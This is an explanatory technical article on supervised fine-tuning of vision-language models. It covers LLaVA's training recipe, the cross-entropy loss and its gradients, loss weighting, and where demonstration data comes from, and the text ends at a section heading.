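# Multimodal supervised fine-tuning on instruction data: how it works and where imitation falls short

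## What multimodal instruction tuning is and where it sits in training

Multimodal supervised fine-tuning, also called visual instruction tuning, is a way of training a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text. Developers collect examples made of an image, an instruction and an answer, and adjust the model until it gives the example answers a high probability. This usually comes after a much longer phase in which the model learns to connect pictures with words, and it turns the model into an assistant that does what a user asks. The model learns to imitate the answers in the training set, and no one scores the answers it would have written itself.

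### One photograph and one question

OpenAI published an exchange in which its 2023 model, GPT-4, was shown a photograph of a man ironing clothes on a board attached to a yellow taxi in city traffic. Asked "What is unusual about this image?", GPT-4 answered that a man was ironing on a board attached to the roof of a moving taxi. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) reused the example in *Visual Instruction Tuning* to test LLaVA, their open VLM.

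To produce such an answer, a VLM has to feed a photograph into a language model, which is built for text. A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list, often of more than 100,000 entries. Each token has its own vector, a row of numbers that the model uses in its calculations. To write, the model calculates a probability for every token on the list, picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats the process.

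A photograph has no tokens of this kind, so most VLMs add two parts in front of the language model. The image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a feature vector. LLaVA uses an encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images with their captions. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and patches 14 pixels wide, the encoder yields 16 × 16 = 256 vectors. These vectors mean nothing to the language model yet, since it has only ever worked with vectors for words. The connector translates them. In LLaVA it is a single matrix of trainable numbers, *W*:

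$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here *X*<sub>v</sub> is the image, *g* the encoder, *Z*<sub>v</sub> the list of feature vectors and *H*<sub>v</sub> the list of visual tokens. Each visual token is a vector of the same length as a word vector. The language model receives the visual tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence and generates its answer after them.

Some current models depart from this plan. The OpenMOSS team's MOSS-VL, presented in the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), keeps the visual tokens outside the text sequence, and its language model draws on them through extra layers inserted at every fourth position. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Xu, Turki and colleagues describe a Swiss public project that has no image encoder inside the model. They convert each image beforehand into codes from a list of 131,072, which the language model handles as it handles words. Supervised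 fine-tuning suits all these designs because each ends in a language model that writes an answer token by token.

### Why captions are not enough

The web has many captioned pictures, which are useful for teaching a model to link images with words. But captions rarely contain questions, so a model trained mainly on them tends to caption the image whatever the user types.

Liu and colleagues gave the taxi photograph and the same question to two models trained on image-text data without visual instruction tuning. BLIP-2, from Salesforce, produced "a man is sitting on the back of a yellow cab". OpenFlamingo, an open version of DeepMind's Flamingo, produced "The man is drying his clothes on the hood of his car." Both answers describe the scene, the second incorrectly, and neither identifies what is odd. LLaVA's answer identified the unusual thing as a man ironing on the back of a vehicle, and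 added that people normally iron at home and that the arrangement looked unsafe.

LLaVA also made mistakes. It called the taxi "a minivan or van". When Liu and colleagues started a new conversation and asked what was happening in the scene, it said the man was holding a portable ladder and didn't mention the ironing board. The training had taught LLaVA to answer the question, but a model that has learned to do this can still misread the picture.

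Liu and colleagues also tested the models on 60 questions about 24 varied images. They expressed each model's score as a percentage of the score a text-only GPT-4 achieved using detailed written descriptions of the images. LLaVA reached 67.3, BLIP-2 38.1 and OpenFlamingo 19.1. Most of LLaVA's lead over BLIP-2 came from the harder questions. LLaVA scored 81.7 on questions that call for several steps of reasoning, compared with 32.9 for BLIP-2, but the two were close on simple conversational questions, at 57.3 and 54.6. BLIP-2 could therefore already answer a fair number of plain questions about what is in a picture without instruction tuning.

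The gap may also be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4 helped write LLaVA's training answers, wrote the reference answers and did the grading. It graded partly on level of detail, which disadvantages a model that answers in a single line.

### From text instructions to visual ones

Text-only language models have the same defect. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, shows a model that has only been pretrained treating an instruction as text to continue, while the instruction-tuned version carries it out. To address this, Google's FLAN project (2021) reworded existing language tasks as instructions and fine-tuned a language model on them. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT (2022) on answers written by hired labelers, then trained it further on human rankings of the model's own answers.

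In the spring of 2023, several groups extended instruction tuning to images. LLaVA and KAUST's MiniGPT-4 appeared in April, and Salesforce followed in May with InstructBLIP, which built on BLIP-2.

LLaVA's training had two steps. Liu and colleagues first took about 595,000 images with captions, put a request for a brief description before each caption, and trained only the connector. They then trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples, with answers written by text-only OpenAI models. They left the image encoder unchanged throughout. On ScienceQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 90.92% to 85.81% when the team skipped the first step and trained directly on the questions.

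These models are now of historical interest. LLaVA's matrix and 158,000 examples are small compared with MOSS-VL, for which the OpenMOSS team used 7.6 million samples in the main fine-tuning stage alone. But most current recipes still follow LLaVA's pattern of connecting the image encoder to the language model on captions and similar data, then fine-tuning on answers.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model further to predict given example answers, called demonstrations. It is a form of imitation learning, in which a model learns to act by copying demonstrations, without receiving a score for its own actions. For a VLM, an action is the choice of the next token. During SFT, the model predicts each token of an answer from the demonstration's earlier tokens, so it never has to continue text it generated itself.

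Demonstrations show much of what an assistant needs, including tone, length, layout and the habit of addressing the question. But a single example answer doesn't show which of two decent answers a reader would prefer, or which of its statements someone checked against the photograph and which are merely typical of similar photographs.

### The order of the training stages

Developers train VLMs in stages because the parts do not fit together at the start. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that in video models, the encoder, the connector and the language model begin from different representations.

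Training usually starts with pretraining on images and text, which makes the model's parts compatible and supplies most of its visual knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Many developers then use preference optimization, which needs preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same image and instruction with one marked as better. The most common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without a separate model to score answers.

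Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on answers it writes itself. Each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, the scores came from a second model that predicted human rankings. According to *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), RL has since moved increasingly towards rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a calculation is correct.

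The developers of two recent model families handle the stages after SFT differently. Alibaba's Qwen team describes the longer process in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The team pretrained the model in four phases on roughly 2.2 trillion tokens in total, training only the connector in the first phase. SFT then used about 1.2 million samples, a third of them text-only.

The next stage was distillation, in which smaller "student" models learn from a stronger "teacher". The students first trained on the teacher's answers, then wrote their own and adjusted their token probabilities towards the teacher's. All the distillation data was text. The last stage was RL. One part used about 30,000 problems with solutions that rules or code could check, and the other rewarded instruction following and answers that people would prefer.

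The Qwen team also used that last part to make the model unlearn "strong but flawed knowledge priors ingrained during SFT". It chose tasks that bring out such errors, including counting objects where the right number is counter-intuitive and reading complex clock faces. Despite all the filtering of its data, the team evidently saw its own SFT stage as a source of errors that it wanted to correct with feedback.

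The OpenMOSS team took the shorter route. MOSS-VL went through supervised stages only, and the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* gives the size of each:

| Stage | Tokens | Samples | Parts that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language alignment | 150.3 billion | 219.4 million | Connecting layers |
| Large-scale multimodal pretraining | 203.0 billion | 139.3 million | Whole model |
| High-quality multimodal pretraining | 459.0 billion | 14.7 million | Whole model |
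| Annealing and long-context training | 450.1 billion | 9.3 million | Whole model |
| SFT | 102.8 billion | 7.6 million | Whole model |
| Realtime-SFT | 34.8 billion | 0.56 million | Whole model |

The two fine-tuning stages make up about a tenth of the tokens. One of them, Realtime-SFT, is unusual because it prepares the model to watch video as it arrives and decide at every frame whether to speak. OpenMOSS marked each frame in the training data for silence or a reply so that the model could learn this decision by imitation. The model learns to predict the marker as it would predict a word.

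Silence is far more common than speech in such data, so the model learned to stay silent when every marker counted equally in the training loss. The team therefore reweighted the loss to give the two choices equal total weight, then adjusted it further for difficulty. After that, training on the demonstrations worked well. The real-time version of MOSS-VL scored 66.0 on a test of whether a model speaks up unprompted at the right moment, compared with 37.5 for the best open streaming model in the comparison.

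MOSS-VL's results on still images and documents are mixed. It beats Qwen3-VL-8B, whose language model has the same origin, 78.0 to 69.1 on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception. It loses 51.1 to 69.6 on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with images, and 89.6 to 96.1 on questions about scanned documents.

The losses may not be due to the missing RL, because the two models also differ in architecture and training data, and OpenMOSS took Qwen's scores from Qwen's own reports, where the test settings may not match. The team points to the lack of a "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and to a training mix aimed at live video. It plans to add RL, so the supervised-only recipe may reflect an early release more than a settled view.

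Other developers order the stages differently. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues placed RL before DPO and added a second round of SFT on long inputs before both. They needed the extra round because ordinary SFT on shorter sequences had lowered the smaller model's score for retrieving information from very long texts from 54.8 to 8.3.

The stages also differ in size. *LoopVL* (2026) used 16.81 billion tokens for SFT and 0.006 billion for the RL that followed, a ratio of about 2,800 to one.

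A few teams question whether the SFT stage needs images. Moonshot AI's Kimi team lists "zero-vision SFT" among the techniques behind *Kimi K2.5* (2026). *Mage-VL* (2026) tested the idea by replacing the visual SFT examples with an equivalent amount of text-only mathematics and code, then applying RL to images and text together. The resulting model was more accurate on average across 24 image benchmarks than the version with visual SFT, and RL reached its best point after 2,175 steps instead of 4,415. The model still trained on images in an earlier stage and during RL.

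## How one image-text example changes the model

Supervised fine-tuning repeats one small operation many thousands of times. The training program takes an example, calculates the probability the model gives to the example's answer, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to raise that probability. A single example from LLaVA's training set illustrates these steps.

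The photograph comes from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and shows people packing suitcases and backpacks into a black SUV in an underground garage. Liu and colleagues pair it with the question "What type of vehicle is featured in the image?" and an answer that begins "The image features a black sport utility vehicle (SUV)".

### From a stored example to one sequence

The program first fits the text into a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking. LLaVA's template starts with a system message, a general instruction to the assistant, followed by a label for the human, the question, a label for the assistant and the answer. A stop marker (`###`) ends the system message and every turn. The program places the image before or after the first question at random.

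The image encoder then turns the photograph into feature vectors, and the connector multiplies them by the matrix *W* to produce visual tokens. The encoder is a stack of layers, and Liu and colleagues used the features from just before the last one. These gave 90.92% accuracy on ScienceQA, compared with 89.96% for features from the last layer. They suspect that the last layer's features represent the whole picture more and its details less.

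The visual tokens and the word vectors now form one sequence. When the question and answer are short, most positions in that sequence hold visual tokens.

One photograph often comes with several questions. LLaVA's conversation examples put them in the same sequence, so each answer depends on the image and all the earlier turns. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open VLM for images and video. Its training program encodes the picture once and attaches each question and answer as a separate branch. An attention mask, which determines which tokens the model can use while it processes a given token, prevents each branch from using tokens in the others. The training examples have four such annotations on average. Using these branches and packing several examples into one long sequence made training about 15 times as efficient.

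### Scoring the answer

The language model makes a prediction at every position, but the training loss includes only some of them. A loss mask, a list of ones and zeros as long as the sequence, selects which ones. LLaVA's mask has ones for the assistant's answers and the stop markers that end them, and zeros for the system message, the image and the user's questions. The model doesn't need to learn to produce the questions because the user will supply them.

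Training includes the stop marker because the model has to learn when an answer is finished. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) describes a training method that weights answer tokens by how strongly they depend on the image. Its developers found that lowering the stop marker's weight too far could affect the length of the model's answers, so they kept it at 1 or above.

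To see the arithmetic, suppose the answer is just "A black SUV", with each word as one token and the stop marker as the fourth. The score for each token is its cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid X_v, X_q, y_{<t})$$

Here *T* is the number of scored tokens, *y*<sub>t</sub> is the token at position *t*, *y*<sub><t</sub> is the demonstration's earlier tokens, *X*<sub>v</sub> is the image, *X*<sub>q</sub> is the question, and *θ* is all the weights that training may change. Researchers call conditioning on the demonstration's earlier tokens teacher forcing.

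| Token | Probability | Loss | Probability minus one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| black | 0.80 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| SUV | 0.25 | 1.39 | −0.75 |
| stop marker | 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.10 |

The mean loss is 0.60. "SUV" accounts for more than half of the total because the model gave it the lowest probability of any token in the answer. The loss would reach zero only if the model gave every token in the answer a probability of one.

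### From the loss to new weights

The last column of the table gives the direction and strength of the correction. Before the model has probabilities, it has a raw score, or logit, for every token on its list. The softmax function turns these logits *z* into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For a correct token *y*, the loss is therefore −*z*<sub>y</sub> plus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. The derivative of that logarithm with respect to any logit *z*<sub>k</sub> is *p*<sub>k</sub>, which gives a very simple gradient:

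$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

The last term is one for the token in the demonstration and zero for every other token. So the gradient for that token is its probability minus one, and the gradient for any other token is its probability.

Suppose that at the third position the model gave "SUV" a probability of 0.25, "car" 0.40, "van" 0.20 and "bus" 0.15. The logit gradients are then −0.75 for "SUV" and +0.40, +0.20 and +0.15 for the others. The program moves each logit against its gradient. A step of size 1 applied directly to the logits would raise the probability of "SUV" from 0.25 to 0.49 and lower that of "car" from 0.40 to 0.25.

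The update pushes "car" down more than "bus" because the model had given "car" more probability, even though "car" would have been correct, since an SUV is a kind of car, and "bus" would have been wrong. The only information the gradient contains about the vehicle is the word in the demonstration.

In practice the program changes weights and leaves the logits to follow. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to work back from the logits through every layer, and finds how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. For LLaVA's connector, the result is

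$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \sum_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i}\, z_i^{\top}$$

where *h*<sub>i</sub> is a visual token and *z*<sub>i</sub> is now the feature vector it came from. The mask gives the image positions no score of their own, so everything the connector learns reaches it through the answer tokens. If the model can already predict "SUV" from the question, its gradient is close to zero and the connector learns almost nothing from that token.

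The program then updates the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

Here *g* is the gradient averaged over a batch of examples, and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Many teams use AdamW, an optimizer that also adjusts the step for each weight based on its past gradients. LLaVA's fine-tuning used batches of 32 and went through the data three times, for a total of roughly 14,800 updates. The question about the garage photograph would appear in about three of them, each time with 31 other examples.

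### What the loss aims at

These small steps all push towards the same target. Let *q*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the demonstrators, whether people or models, answer *y* when they receive the image and instruction *x*. Summed over its tokens, the loss for a whole answer is −log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*). To find its average over the demonstrators' answers, one can add and subtract log *q*:

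$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log q(y \mid x)\right]}_{H(q)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\right]}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)}$$

*H*(*q*) is the entropy of the demonstrators' answers, a measure of how varied they are, and training can't change it. The other term is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrators to the model, called "forward" because it averages over the demonstrators' answers rather than the model's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer exactly as often as the demonstrators do.

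The model also learns to copy demonstrators' mistakes. Suppose that 60% of demonstrators write "SUV" for the garage photograph, 30% write "car" and 10% wrongly write "bus". A model that matches these proportions has an expected loss of 0.90. A more accurate model, which gives "bus" a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest between "SUV" and "car" in the same two-to-one ratio, has a higher expected loss of 1.04. Training on these demonstrations would therefore make the more accurate model worse, by raising its probability of "bus" toward 10%.

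The derivation assumes unlimited examples and a model flexible enough to match any distribution. Real datasets often have only one answer for a given image and question, so what the model learns about one image depends on many similar ones. Occasional errors in the data may also never appear in the model's output. If the model always outputs its most probable token, it will answer "SUV" in this case and never give the wrong answers, which make up the other 10%. Errors that most demonstrators share will remain, because the wrong answer is then the most probable one.

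Forward KL also heavily penalizes the model for leaving out answers that demonstrators give. As the model's probability for such an answer approaches zero, the loss on that answer grows without limit, so a model that can't match the demonstrators exactly gets a lower loss by spreading its probability over everything they write. The penalty for answers that no demonstrator gave is weaker. These answers raise the loss only by taking probability away from the demonstrated ones, so a harmless paraphrase and a dangerous falsehood of equal probability raise it by the same amount.

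The formula has no term for truth, reader preference or harm. These can affect training only through *q*, which depends on the people or models that write the answers and on whoever selects them. This can work well, because a model that imitates accurate descriptions learns to describe pictures accurately, to the extent that it can. But the loss is an average, so a long description can have a low loss even though one of its few important words names the wrong object.

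### Which weights the update changes

The same loss can train one part of the model or several. In LLaVA's first stage, Liu and colleagues trained only the connector, making one pass through the captioned images in batches of 128 with a learning rate of 2 × 10<sup>−3</sup>. The language model's weights stayed fixed, but gradients still passed through it to the connector. In the second stage, they trained the language model as well and lowered the learning rate to 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>.

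A new connector gets a higher learning rate than the language model because it hasn't learned anything yet and must change a great deal before the language model can use its output. Large updates to the language model could damage what it has already learned from a vast amount of text.

*LoopVL* kept its image encoder frozen throughout, as LLaVA did. Freezing the encoder saves memory and prevents a comparatively small set of instruction data from degrading its general visual features. But if the encoder gives two different details the same features, no connector or language model can tell them apart.

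*Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), the report on the InternVL 2.5 model family, describes a more gradual approach. For the version with 8 billion parameters, the developers first trained the connector alone at a learning rate of 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. They then trained the encoder and connector together at 1 × 10<sup>−5</sup> to improve the encoder's handling of material that is rare on the web, such as mathematical charts and text in many languages. The lower rate was meant to preserve what the encoder had already learned. In the last stage, instruction tuning, they trained the whole model at 4 × 10<sup>−5</sup>.

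The encoder was trained with a smaller language model but also worked with larger ones, so the 38- and 78-billion-parameter versions skipped the encoder stage. Instruction tuning still updated their encoders.

Clark and colleagues trained every part of Molmo2 from the start, with separate learning rates for the encoder, connector and language model. When the encoder is trained, the choice between SFT and DPO also affects the visual features it learns.

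Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, list low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as another option. LoRA leaves an existing weight matrix *M* alone and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$M' = M + BA$$

If *M* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the number in *M*. Trainers usually start with *B* at zero so that the model's outputs are unchanged when training begins. LoRA restricts how far and in which directions the model can move, but training still pushes it toward the demonstrators' answers.

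### Balancing long and short answers

A batch can contain both long descriptions and one-word replies, so the developers have to decide how much each should count. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* puts the usual choices into one formula. If token *i* belongs to an answer of *x*<sub>i</sub> tokens and has loss *ℓ*<sub>i</sub>, then

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\,\ell_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{x_i^{\alpha}}$$

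With *α* = 0, every token counts equally. With *α* = 1, every answer does. InternVL 2.5 uses *α* = 0.5, which divides by the square root of the length, although its developers call the method "square averaging". For a batch with one 200-token caption and one single-token answer, the weights come out as follows:

| Averaging | Caption's share of the weight | Short answer's share | Short answer's token compared with one caption token |
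|---|---|---|---|
| By token | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1 |
| By example | 50% | 50% | 200 |
| By square root of length | 93.4% | 6.6% | 14 |

InternVL's developers found that averaging the loss by token biased the gradients towards long answers and lowered benchmark scores, which often depend on short replies. Averaging by example instead made the model favor short answers, which made it less pleasant to use.

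The preference for short answers follows from the loss weights. Suppose demonstrators respond to the same request with a one-token answer half the time and a 200-token caption the other half. If the loss is averaged over all tokens, the optimum is for the model to give each answer 50% probability. Dividing each answer's loss by its length raises the short answer's optimal probability to 99.5%, and dividing by the square root of the length raises it to 93%. The shift is smaller when the instruction makes the expected length clear, as "answer in one word" does.

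Square-root normalization is still popular. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a switch from averaging by example to a per-token loss normalized by the square root, to balance text with multimodal data. Clark and colleagues weight each token by 4/√*n*, where *n* is the answer's length, but use fixed weights of 0.1 for video captions and 0.2 for tasks where the model points at objects. Their video captions can exceed 4,000 tokens, so with equal token weights, one such caption would count as much as 4,000 multiple-choice answers.

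They also tested the weighting on smaller runs with only video data, where it raised the average score on questions from 64.0 to 64.8 and lowered the caption score from 40.0 to 39.5. These differences are small but in the direction the arithmetic suggests. LoopVL's SFT stage kept plain averaging by token, so square-root weighting is not universal.

### Training on the question too

Zhou and colleagues changed the loss mask itself. They argue that a model trained only on answers can take a shortcut, using the question to guess a likely reply and ignoring the picture. Their method therefore scores the instruction as well:

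$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i}\log p_\theta(x^{I}_i \mid X_v, x^{I}_{<i}) - \sum_{i}\log p_\theta(x^{A}_i \mid X_v, X_I, x^{A}_{<i})$$

The first sum covers the tokens of the instruction *X*<sub>I</sub>, and the second covers those of the answer. In ordinary training, the model receives the word "vehicle" in the question about the garage photograph but isn't trained to predict it. The new loss also trains the model to predict that word from the picture and the few words before it.

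Some parts of an instruction have little to do with any picture, so Zhou and colleagues left out the system message, the speaker labels and the stock phrases that specify a task or an answer format. They found these phrases by counting which sentences occurred most often in the training data.

Zhou and colleagues trained five VLMs, with language models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on the same data with and without training on the instructions. Training on the instructions raised average scores on general questions about images by only 0.2% to 1.5% in relative terms. The gains were much larger for captioning (up to 17.6%) and for reading text, charts and documents (up to 8.8%). To measure how much the picture contributed, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer given the real picture with its log-probability given random noise. In the smallest model, the picture's contribution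 was 9% greater after training on the instructions.

The paper reports that its method wins on all the benchmarks, but its results table has exceptions. The smallest model's score on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, fell from 57.48 to 56.89, and the 3-billion-parameter model's perception score on MME, a broad test of image understanding, fell from 1,475.51 to 1,431.12.

The improvement in reading text may also have a simpler cause. Some training instructions contain text copied from the image as a hint, so a model that learns to predict the instruction practices reading directly. For captioning, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the broader loss preserves more of the skill the model learned from captions in pretraining. Both explanations are compatible with better use of the image, but neither requires the model to rely on the image more when it answers ordinary questions, where scores barely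 changed.

### Letting the image and the question interact

Besides the loss mask, which selects the predictions that count toward the loss, training uses an attention mask, which limits the information each prediction can use. In most language models this mask is causal, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. When the image comes before the question, the language model processes the visual tokens without the question. It therefore represents the garage image the same way whether the user asks about the vehicle or the number of suitcases, and only later tokens can pick out what is relevant. LLaVA randomly places the image before or after the question, which avoids this limitation in the examples where the question comes first.

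LoopVL removes the restriction with a bidirectional prefix mask. The image and instruction tokens form a prefix and can all attend to each other, so the representations of the visual tokens can depend on the question. Answer tokens can attend to the whole prefix and to earlier answer tokens. The prefix can't attend to the answer, because the correct tokens would then leak into the prefix and the model could get a low loss by copying them.

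This mask doesn't work with the loss that Zhou and colleagues propose, because each token in the instruction can already attend to the next one. Predicting that next token would therefore teach the model nothing about the picture. To train on the instruction, a developer needs to apply a causal mask to it.

LoopVL's published ablations vary how often the model repeats its layers, so the effect of the mask remains unclear. In Molmo2, Clark and colleagues more directly test a narrower change, which lets visual tokens attend to later visual tokens, even those from other frames or images. In their video-only runs, this change raised the average question-answering score from 64.4 to 64.8 and the caption score from 38.5 to 39.5.

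## Where the example answers come from

GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's example answers about the garage photograph without seeing it. Liu and colleagues used models that accepted only text, so they had to represent each picture as text before asking for questions and answers about it. Developers have since used other sources, including existing research datasets, models that accept images, and people. The choice of source matters because the loss trains a model to copy the source's mistakes along with its good answers.

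### A teacher that only reads

The garage photograph came with five captions and a list of bounding boxes (rectangles around objects). One entry is "person: [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]". If the numbers give the left, top, right and bottom edges as fractions of the picture, this person stands right of center and takes up about a tenth of the width and nearly half the height. A backpack's box is lower and further left. GPT-4 could work out counts and positions from such a list, but not the color of the backpack or the look on anyone's face.

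Liu and colleagues wrote a few examples by hand for each type of answer, and GPT-4 used these examples as patterns. They and the existing COCO annotations were the only human labeling the method needed. GPT-4 then produced 58,000 conversation samples, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers that call for reasoning. One reasoning question about the garage is what challenges the people face, and the answer is about fitting all their luggage into the SUV. The team also tried the cheaper ChatGPT but found GPT-4 consistently better, for instance at spatial reasoning.

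The conversations had to read as if the assistant were looking at the image. GPT-4's guesses therefore read just like facts from a caption, and the student trains on both the same way.

In *ShareGPT4V*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) reprint an example based on a photograph of children on a railway platform. Its captions conflict about the train, which is about to arrive in one, pulling up in another and slowly leaving in a third. GPT-4's description combines these accounts. People are waiting for a train to arrive, the train is already on the tracks, and some of the people are anticipating its departure. The description also includes a backpack at the far left and a guess that someone set it down while waiting. Chen and colleagues mark parts of the text as hallucinations, statements that the image does not support.

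In *To See is to Believe*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023) found that LLaVA's data contains wrong answers to questions about details such as color and location. Bounding boxes can also lead the teacher to describe things that the student can barely make out, because they list objects in obscure corners of a picture.

A text-only teacher works much better when the text describes the image completely. Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Molmo and PixMo*, had a language model write the code for 255,000 charts, tables, diagrams and documents. The language model then wrote 2.3 million question-answer pairs from the code, without seeing the images. The code contains every number in a chart, so the teacher doesn't have to estimate a bar's height. The team also rendered 826,000 clock faces set to known times. The method only works for pictures that a program can draw, which excludes photographs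 of real scenes.

### Labels turned into conversations

Researchers had labeled millions of images before anyone trained a VLM to chat, and these labels can become demonstrations too. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) converted more than 200 public datasets into one chat format, producing 24 million samples.

The team used Anthropic's model Claude to study each dataset's annotations, plan how to turn them into conversations, and write a conversion script. People reviewed every script before the full run and inspected a random sample of its output. The work took six forms, depending on the original labels:

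| Original data | Conversion |
|---|---|
| Questions about images | Group questions about one image into a conversation; list the options for multiple-choice questions and give a reason with the answer |
| Captions | Put a request such as "Describe this image" before the unchanged caption |
| Positions and spatial relations | Turn relations into yes/no questions with explanations, and coordinates into words such as "left" or "above" |
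| Documents | Supply the pages as a list of images, with a series of questions; add calculation steps or supporting facts if the source has them |
| Text in images | Ask for an exact transcription, and sometimes for an explanation of what the text means or how it is structured |
| Categories and detected objects | Turn each label into a question that asks for a decision; add an explanation if the source has a description |

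If a dataset contains the annotation "cat left of dog", a script could turn it into the question "Is the cat to the left of the dog?" and the answer "Yes, the cat is on the left and the dog is on the right." Each example takes little work because nobody has to look at the picture again. Most of the work is in understanding 200 different annotation formats.

If the original annotator confused left and right, the converted answer repeats the error in a full, confident sentence. Conversion scripts also add errors. The FineVision reviewers looked for fields that a script had missed and templates that broke on unusual entries. One such bug can damage thousands of examples in the same way.

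Annotations also tend to list only what is in a picture. If a script only rephrased true relations as questions, every answer would be "yes", and a model could reach a low loss by agreeing with everything. When Deitke and colleagues collected data for pointing at objects, they included requests for objects that were not in the image, so that the model would learn to handle such requests.

The answers in the old datasets also suit a benchmark better than a user. They are often a word or two long. Answers in ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, have no commas in their numbers, and those in a similar set for documents must use the document's exact wording. Deitke and colleagues therefore put a tag such as "vqa2:" before the questions from each such dataset. The model learned to associate the clipped style with the tag and not to use it in ordinary conversation.

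### Teachers that see the image

GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, removed the most obvious weakness of LLaVA's data, which was written by a model that could not see the images. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4V 110,000 COCO photographs with detailed box annotations from the LVIS dataset. It wrote a conversation and a description for each photograph, and these make up the 220,000 examples of LVIS-Instruct4V.

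The team then trained LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA's successor, with the new conversations in place of LLaVA's original instruction data. The 13-billion-parameter version improved from 70.7 to 76.7 on the 60-question test that LLaVA's developers had written, and from 35.4 to 40.2 on MM-Vet, a broader test of VLMs. But its score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, fell from 85.9 to 85.3. The 7-billion-parameter version fell further, from 85.9 to 84.0. Training on both datasets raised both versions to 86.0.

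The drop is small but surprising, since the new teacher could see which objects were present. One possible reason is that longer, more detailed answers train the student to make more claims about each picture. Wang and colleagues did not test this separately.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4V to caption images and adapted the prompt to each image's source. For landmarks, they asked for the name and location. The 100,000 captions averaged 942 characters, compared with 609 for LLaVA's detailed descriptions and 52 for COCO's human-written captions. Replacing 3.5% of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data with these captions raised the 13-billion-parameter model's MME score by 22 points, a small gain given that such models score well above 1,000.

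GPT-4V was too expensive for the number of captions the team wanted for pretraining, so the team fine-tuned a captioning model on GPT-4V's first 100,000 captions and used it to describe another 1.2 million images. This took about 44 days of computing on a single A100 graphics processor, or roughly three seconds per caption. Ten volunteers then compared the two models' captions on 100 images. They preferred GPT-4V in 38.2% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model in 35.3%, and rated the rest as comparable. Choosing the better caption didn't require the volunteers to check each statement, so a vivid caption with invented details could have won.

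Later teams wanted answers to include reasoning as well as description. For *MAmmoTH-VL*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked at 1,000 examples from each of 153 public datasets. They kept 58 datasets as they were, discarded 35 and marked 60 for rewriting because the answers in these were sound but too brief. A text-only Llama model turned captions into questions and answers. InternVL2-Llama3-76B, an open VLM, rewrote everything else, using the image and the original short answer to write a longer one with intermediate steps.

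With this procedure, the teacher explains an answer that someone else has already supplied, which is easier than finding one. But it can invent steps that lead to the right answer and don't match the picture. Guo and colleagues found hallucinations in the rewritten data, especially in answers about charts and text in images, so they had the same InternVL2 model check each pair against its image. They assumed that a model is better at verifying an answer than at writing one. The finished dataset has 12 million examples. The team used only open models, which avoided GPT-4's fees and license restrictions.

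Companies with strong models of their own can use them to write the example answers. In its *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun describes collecting millions of prompts from open datasets and having an unnamed internal frontier model answer them. Fixed rules then filtered out answers with faults such as endless repetition, and a text search removed overlaps with benchmark questions. Neither filter compares an answer with its image. For Qwen3-VL, Qwen's developers included a check by reward models derived from the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*.

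StepFun's approach is convenient, but outsiders can't examine the teacher model, so it's hard to trace strange behavior in the student model back to its source.

### People who describe pictures aloud

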